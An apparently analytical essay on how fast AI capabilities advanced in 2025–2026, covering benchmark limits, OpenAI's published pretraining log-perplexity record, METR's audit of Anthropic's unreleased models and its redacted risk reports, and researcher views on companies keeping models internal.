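Leaked test questions and tuning to benchmarks hide a lag between companies, but over time they push the trend in scores upwards. If each new model has been trained on more of the test, scores rise even when ability doesn't. Selecting models for high scores can have a similar effect without any leak. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

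Measured progress also depends on the kind of task. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, too little to rule one out. METR's chart is also weighted toward such checkable tasks. Witkin says its tasks mostly lack features such as other people to deal with, tight limits on resources and serious penalties for mistakes, and he criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of programmers.

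In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart and the ECI with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. He finds that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that models can handle in practice. He also reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Overstating the growth rate is more relevant to the question of a plateau than overstating the current task length. If he is right, progress on real work could slow while benchmark scores kept climbing.

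OpenAI's published success rates don't show that happening yet. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. A 50% horizon on this work would therefore be no more than a few hours, well below METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI adds that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so these figures may also reflect the choice of tasks.

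## OpenAI's internal training record, published in November 2026

Benchmarks test a model after post-training. In late November 2026, OpenAI published figures for the quality of the base model after pretraining, before post-training begins, for thirteen of its models going back to GPT-3.5. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures show competitors where the company stands, but he published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure.

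The figures also let outsiders check reports by journalists and researchers in late 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall. At the time, nobody outside the companies had an internal record to compare with those reports.

### How log-perplexity works

A base model reads a text token by token and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

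log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.81, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens each time. A lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

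Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as Raschka does, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. Pachocki expects more major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, which means the average uncertainty is that of a coin toss.

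He describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 gives bits per token. By that measure, GPT-3.5 needed 1.43 bits per token of the test text, and the mathematics model needed 1.10.

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on these numbers to judge its pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

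Unlike most benchmarks, log-perplexity has no perfect score that a model can reach and then stay at. It does have a floor, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, but nobody knows how high that floor is. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable error. If it were zero, the same fall would have removed only a sixth. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. A flat stretch in log-perplexity could therefore be mistaken for a plateau in ability.

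### The curve, model by model

The table gives values for the models that can be matched to a number. The values for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which measures models after post-training.

| Model | Public release | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | AECI |
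|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | Unclear | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Not given |

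Log-perplexity fell by less than 0.01 in the more than two years between GPT-4 and o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar plateau in OpenAI's chart through December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 is the one clear exception in between. Improvement resumes with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 is roughly level with GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra has far lower log-perplexity, and an internal model that OpenAI had not released is lower still.

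Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Much of the earlier decline came from a single drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3 the rate was nearer 0.004 a year, so the acceleration from that period to 2026 was greater than 7.1-fold.

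The chart plots models by release date, but pretraining ends earlier. If OpenAI's release lag was between two and seven months, the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, the break occurred inside the company between July and December 2025. During those months, commentators were taking GPT-5 as proof of a plateau.

### Testing the reports of a wall

The best known of the late-2024 stories was Bloomberg's report of disappointing results at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which covered Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI found a similar pattern in released models. For a year, the leading companies had released smaller models that did surprisingly well, but no larger ones that were dramatically better. Google, for example, had not released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier.

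In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, gave a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, the policy analyst Dean Ball summarised the talk as saying that the pretraining era was ending because developers had run out of internet data. Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that Sutskever had made the narrower claim that pretraining "as we know it" was ending, meaning the quick expansion made possible by internet text.

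That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl examined the wider claim. According to Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they described a newly common belief that making models bigger no longer worked, because no company had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. On this view, developers would instead have to use more computation each time a model answered. The essay also advised giving less weight to industry insiders, who have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

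According to OpenAI's own record, the people who reported a stall were right about its base models. The company released Orion, the large model in Bloomberg's story, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its log-perplexity was about 0.034 below GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which agrees with reports that Orion improved by less than people had hoped. GPT-4.5 still predicted the test code better than any earlier OpenAI model.

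The AECI scores show why OpenAI had little reason to build on GPT-4.5 right away. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and some of that gain may have come from better post-training. o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same log-perplexity. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

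It is harder to tell whether bigger models were bringing smaller returns. Researchers normally expect each tenfold increase in computing power to lower the loss by a smaller absolute amount, so a modest improvement from GPT-4.5 could still have fit the expected pattern. Checking this requires knowing how much computing power was used to train each model, so Raschka wants the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI may have trained much larger models and gained little, or it may have trained few of them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that part of the flat stretch came from choosing smaller base models.

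The broader conclusion, that AI progress as a whole was stalling, was false. Epoch AI's index rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 153.8 for GPT-5.2, while log-perplexity barely moved. Epoch AI attributes the faster progress after 2024 to heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation when models are run, and models that write out their reasoning. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

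Something similar happened at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss. Their AECI scores still rose from 130 to 133 to 140. All three models are mid-sized, so they don't show what Anthropic's largest unreleased models had achieved.

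The plateau claim also failed as a prediction about pretraining, because the stall at OpenAI ended. Sutskever's narrower claim may be right, because the fall in 2026 doesn't show that ordinary internet text could still produce large gains. OpenAI could have relied on new data, better methods or more computing power.

OpenAI's internal record shows less progress between 2023 and 2025 than its public one. Pretraining stalled while scores rose, so outsiders who inferred from the scores that pretraining was going well would also have been wrong.

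### Doubts about the curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reported the suggestion, doubts it but accepts that it is possible.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to a larger tokenizer, o200k, with GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a bigger vocabulary can cut the same text into fewer, longer pieces, each harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. If o200k cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 on the old tokenizer, a clear improvement on GPT-4 that the chart would hide. The switch can't by itself explain the steep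 fall in 2026, because it came two years earlier.

The test set is also small, which Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits, so the average loss is noisy. If, to take an invented figure, the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be about 0.02 with 10,000 tokens and 0.002 with a million. Even an error of 0.02 is far too small to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.76, and much of it would cancel because all the models are evaluated on the same test set. But it could obscure GPT-4.5's advantage, and it would make the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 meaningless.

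Measuring the curve on code is a more serious problem. A developer that trains on more code will probably get a base model that predicts code better, and Raschka cites the share of code in the training mix as an example of what developers still have to work out. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, part of the fall could reflect specialisation rather than a general gain. Specialisation is unlikely to explain the whole fall, given the mathematical results, though post-training also contributed to those results. A second curve measured on general text would help, and Pachocki himself says that text is the better test for comparing the oldest models with recent ones.

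The curves of different companies aren't comparable either, because developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. Microsoft's head of AI made this point about the companies' scores, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but the two sets of values don't show which company is ahead. Pachocki replied that developers could find transferable ways to compare base models if they made transparency a goal.

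Finally, log-perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. He argues that pretraining creates the abilities that later training draws out, so progress in pretraining is likely to stay informative when today's benchmarks no longer are. Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a finished model will be, but it can rank models with different post-training badly. For example, GPT-4.5 was ahead of o3 by log-perplexity but trailed it by 12 points on AECI.

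### Could outsiders have foreseen the fall?

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, though AI has made meaningful design contributions to its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that METR should have started from this ordinary explanation. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems, applied the research it had accumulated in that time, and used computing power it had not yet been able to use. The first result was a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which was long enough for another large training run. gw presents this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it.

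OpenAI's statements fit that account. When it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model completed a two-year research effort, while Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised much larger gains (The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September launch announcement, also credited years of research, including work on pretraining. But all of these statements came from OpenAI itself, after its base models had begun to improve.

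Some outsiders expected scaling to resume. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern of using about a hundred times the compute of the previous GPT model, its pretraining would have required 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That would have occupied at least 200,000 chips for months, while OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's researchers therefore expected scaling to pause while companies built more data centres, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

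A commenter under the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made the same argument with a date, saying that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when developers would finish gigawatt data centre campuses such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Anyone could follow the construction of these sites, so an outsider in 2025 could reasonably have predicted larger pretraining runs in 2026.

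Outsiders had less basis for predicting the size of the improvement. They could not see whether OpenAI's research had solved its pretraining problems, and a large run could have disappointed again, as Orion had. Even if they had forecast the loss correctly, they would not have known what the new models could do. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at these levels of perplexity. Computing power alone was also an unreliable guide. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, under a tenth of the run that You had described.

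Publishing the log-perplexity chart in September 2025 would probably have made the misreading worse. Apart from GPT-4.5, it would have shown a nearly flat line since GPT-4, just as people were concluding from GPT-5 that scaling had failed. Outsiders also needed to know what OpenAI was training, how much computing power it was using, and whether early results were better than those of the models in the chart.

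## METR's audit of Anthropic's unreleased models

In the autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to study how strong the company's unreleased models were and how quickly they were improving. Outsiders had lacked such records for OpenAI a year earlier. The results, published on 5 November, let readers compare the trend in Anthropic's announced models with the trend inside the company.

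### What METR could examine

METR ran the study from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic's invitation. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

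METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's internal rate of progress had risen, how much of any rise came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent a further rise. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), the data METR received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, code output, staff surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics that were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones.

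METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR had expert help but depended on the company for much of what it saw. It called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow", and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests, The Indian Express reports.

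In return for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's text, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also added a table of the key evidence, marking what it could and couldn't discuss.

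### Announced models alone, and with Models 2 to 4

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by this measure, the company made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The interval corresponds to 18 to 34 months of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

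METR's overall judgement is less precise than this statistic. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate of 1.9 includes three models that outsiders could not see, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Among the models outsiders could see, Claude Mythos Preview stood well above Anthropic's steady earlier trend, but the models on general sale soon afterwards were nearer to that trend. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* gives AECI scores of 154.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview, though Anthropic based the comparison on only 11 benchmarks. thezvi writes that someone who looked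 only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed.

Later models were needed to test that argument because a single jump and a faster pace would both put Mythos Preview about 6 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 improved by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. If this was a single jump, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the trend. If the pace instead rose to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025, models should be 6.1 points above the trend after six months, around the time of Mythos Preview, and 12.2 points above it after a year.

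In April 2026, the two explanations predicted scores 5.8 and 6.1 points above the line, too close to tell apart. By October, their predictions differed by more than 6 points, close to six months of progress at the old rate. Models 3 and 4 finished training around then, so they were the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations. According to thezvi, the single-jump explanation no longer fits once METR's chart includes the internal models.

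| Evidence | AECI growth compared with the earlier rate | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Announced models, read as one jump at Mythos Preview | Unchanged after the jump | Progress continues at the old speed |
| Announced models, read as a faster trend (Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5) | 1.7 times | Progress has sped up |
| Announced models plus Models 2, 3 and 4 (METR) | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Progress has sped up and is staying fast |

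Infobae reports that the unreleased models explain why METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. The difference is small. It comes to 2.7 points a year at the old rate of 13.6 points, and METR's interval easily includes 1.7. Whether there was a single jump or a faster trend matters much more. A single jump would have implied about 14 points of progress over the next year, while a faster trend would have implied about 26.

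None of these readings implies a plateau. Even on the most cautious one, Anthropic's models jumped once and then kept improving at their earlier speed. Anyone looking only at the announced models would have missed part of an acceleration, which is a different error from the one people made about GPT-5. It is closer to the case in which a steady release lag delays when outsiders see a change of pace.

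The postponement was short. Within days of METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying variant of Model 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Model 3 finished training in August or September, so the release came between about six weeks and a little over three months later. In the new system card, Anthropic estimated its pace at 1.88 times the earlier one, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. It also wrote that a change of slope now described the trend better than the one-time jump it had previously reported.

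METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released version to keep it below a safety threshold, but his only evidence is the difference itself. Post-training often weakens one ability while improving another, which could also explain the difference.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

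METR found the acceleration surprising because it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Each gain usually takes more computing power and research than the last, so inputs have to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. If compute was growing no faster than before, something else must have grown a great deal to double the pace.

METR's best guess is that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. That fits Anthropic's earlier view that AI had not driven the large gains in Mythos Preview. Thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible, who said they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic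 said this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

The 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in the pace of research, so it does not mean that AI made research 80% faster or doubled the pace on its own. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's extra contribution, the pace would still have been 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI raised it by a factor of about 1.6. This is only one way to divide the credit, and it assumes METR's middle estimates are correct. If the overall pace were 3 times the earlier one, the same calculation would give a factor of slightly over 2.

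Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of its strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the person finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

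METR also studied the inputs to AI progress and saw no evidence that limits on computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Benchmarks can't provide this kind of evidence because they measure only finished models. But METR changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so readers can't judge which bottlenecks came closest to limiting progress.

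METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

### Two versions of the August Risk Report

Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report assessing the dangers its models pose. The second one came out on 14 August 2026, two days after METR's study began, and covered February to July. A private version contains information that Anthropic left out of the public one. Anthropic's September system card links to the public version through a file named "Redacted Risk Report", so a careful reader could have known that information was missing, but not what it was.

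In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its products. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating. Models already scored close to the maximum on its best tests of research tasks.

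METR reviewed both versions of the report, along with other non-public data. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

A reader of the public version would have concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but that the company had not reached the doubling it treats as a warning sign. The reader would not have suspected a plateau. METR judged that someone who also had the private information would have concluded that the acceleration was greater and the warning sign nearer. METR based this judgement on other data as well, so it is hard to say how much the private version alone would have corrected the reader's impression.

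The public version was right about the direction of progress but understated its speed. An official using it to decide when to require stronger testing might have planned for one year's progress in a period that produced nearly two years' worth.

Anthropic's public statement may still have been accurate. It concerned only how much AI sped up the research, and METR's middle estimates imply a factor of about 1.6 in October. The overall pace was closer to double the earlier one because other improvements also contributed. A reader who took "not yet twice as fast" to describe the overall pace would have been misled, even if the statement was accurate. METR's wider range leaves open the possibility that AI alone had already doubled the pace, but METR doesn't claim this.

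thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* called the company's own report a moderately positive surprise because it revealed problems Anthropic did not have to reveal. That praise assumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which outside readers couldn't check. METR found that the redactions made one important number look better, though this doesn't show that Anthropic omitted the worst of it.

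In May, METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered uninformative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The August report at least addressed that possibility directly.

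In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In November, one day after releasing Mythos 5.2, it updated its S-1, the filing that describes a company to investors before it sells shares in the United States, to say that it had met the threshold. The threshold is met when Anthropic either observes or expects such acceleration, and the company said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

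thezvi thinks Anthropic should have reached this conclusion in the Mythos 5.2 system card. When Anthropic refitted its trend 100 times to measure the uncertainty, 32 of the results showed a pace at least twice the earlier one. He argues that the company could not then claim with confidence that AI fell short of doubling its progress. Anthropic could reply that the threshold concerns AI's contribution and the refits measure progress from every cause. That reply would have been stronger if METR had not attributed most of the acceleration to AI a few days earlier.

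### How reliable the estimate is

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from scores that Anthropic produced on an index it designed. METR decided how to interpret the scores, but outsiders can't recalculate the result because some of the benchmarks and most of the supporting evidence are private. METR did test the early version of Model 3 itself and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, which supports the view that the internal gains were real. This testing doesn't measure the rate of progress, which would require a longer series of models. thezvi interprets the results as showing that METR had time for only a few tests.

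Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors might like to hear of rapid progress. But the result also brought the company to its own safety threshold, two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. It is hard to say which pressure was stronger, and METR's right to publish its own conclusions limited the influence of both.

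METR gives several reasons why the estimated acceleration of 1.9 times might be too high. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, for example, the acceleration would be about 1.6 times. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

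It also gives reasons the figure might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and more automation could raise them again. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the practical effects of Anthropic's models. METR's staff disagreed about how to combine all this evidence, so they did not settle on a range narrower than 1.3 to 3.

Even if the figure is right, it describes only one company, and part of the jump at Mythos Preview was Claude catching up with its rivals. thezvi still counts that as an acceleration. He argues that Claude has weaknesses that have always lowered its score on Epoch AI's index, and that Mythos Preview presumably shares them, so its no longer trailing is a change in the trend. That is a fair point about Anthropic's own pace, but one company catching up does little to change the trend for the best models across all companies.

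The evidence on whether other companies also sped up is mixed. If Anthropic had advanced at 1.9 times its old rate while its rivals stayed near 15 points a year, it would have gained about 11 points on them in twelve months, or nearly nine months of their progress. Part of that gain would have gone into catching up. But Amodei wrote in late November that the US frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that some rivals had also sped up or that the AECI exaggerates Anthropic's gains. OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, which fits the idea that rivals sped up. However, OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index rose by only 16.4 points a year, which fits the idea that the AECI exaggerates Anthropic's gains. No outsider has had comparable access to OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models to measure how fast they were improving.

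People who follow the field closely had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. By thezvi's account, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi himself was less surprised, pointing out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from six weeks earlier, had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

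### The dispute over the redactions

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He said the redacted information was commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress.

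METR acknowledged in the report that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important question. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together, so full disclosure would not have settled everything. But it would have let outsiders argue for a different interpretation. thezvi accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, though he would have preferred fewer.

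McCandlish's argument is stronger for the causes of the speed-up than for its size. A rival that learned which research methods had worked could copy them, but it would learn very little from a growth rate about how to match it. Yet KSL reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Within days, Anthropic published its own estimate in the Mythos 5.2 card, which suggests that the overall rate, at least, was not very sensitive. In December it went further and published its pretraining loss curve.

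Future assessments may be easier to check. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. McCandlish said this arrangement is separate from the one behind the November report.

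Anthropic still chooses its evaluators under the new terms, and OpenAI also chooses its own. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the unredacted report and ask what else the company knows.

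## What researchers and employees say about the size of the gap

METR could study Anthropic's records because Anthropic invited it. Outsiders depend mostly on what people in the industry tell them about models at OpenAI, Google and the other developers, and about whatever Anthropic has trained since October 2026. Those people disagree about how far ahead the internal models are.

### What 25 researchers expected

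*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most systematic collection of such views. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with the 25 researchers who agreed out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, and the rest through papers and conference workshops.

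The interviewers asked participants whether companies would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal. Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies would sell a weaker version and keep the full one internal.

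Twelve transcripts include the argument that releasing such a model would help competitors. Computing power comes up in ten, since chips can't run experiments while they serve customers. A former frontier-company scientist guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If that guess is right, selling access would be the better use of the chips only if customers paid more than ten times the cost of the computing. Six participants worried about security, including the risk that rivals might copy the model's abilities from its answers.

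Ten transcripts mention money as a reason companies might not keep their models secret. A startup founder argued that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue. Seven participants expected governments to step in, and one frontier-company researcher thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. A few said that companies know too little about other fields to exploit a model alone, or that secrets escape through spies, staff who change jobs and parallel discovery.

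These answers are forecasts about models that participants expected in the future, so they don't measure the gap in 2025. About six in seven invitees did not take part. The paper's abstract also gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies would "increasingly" reserve advanced coding or research models for themselves, without reconciling the two figures. Even specialists can lose track of which models are public. The paper's introduction credits a version of GPT-5 with the 2025 olympiad gold, but OpenAI's unreleased model achieved that result.

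The six conditional answers in the forecast have come closest to what has happened so far. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were contributing substantially to the company's research by October 2026. Anthropic still released a variant of Model 3, one of the strongest of those models, within months, but the variant was weaker at AI research than the version METR had tested.

### Why the gap might be small

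Competition is the main reason to expect a small gap. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). A company that delays a release can therefore miss its chance to launch in first place. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.4 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later with 153.8, so Google would have launched in second place if it had waited another month.

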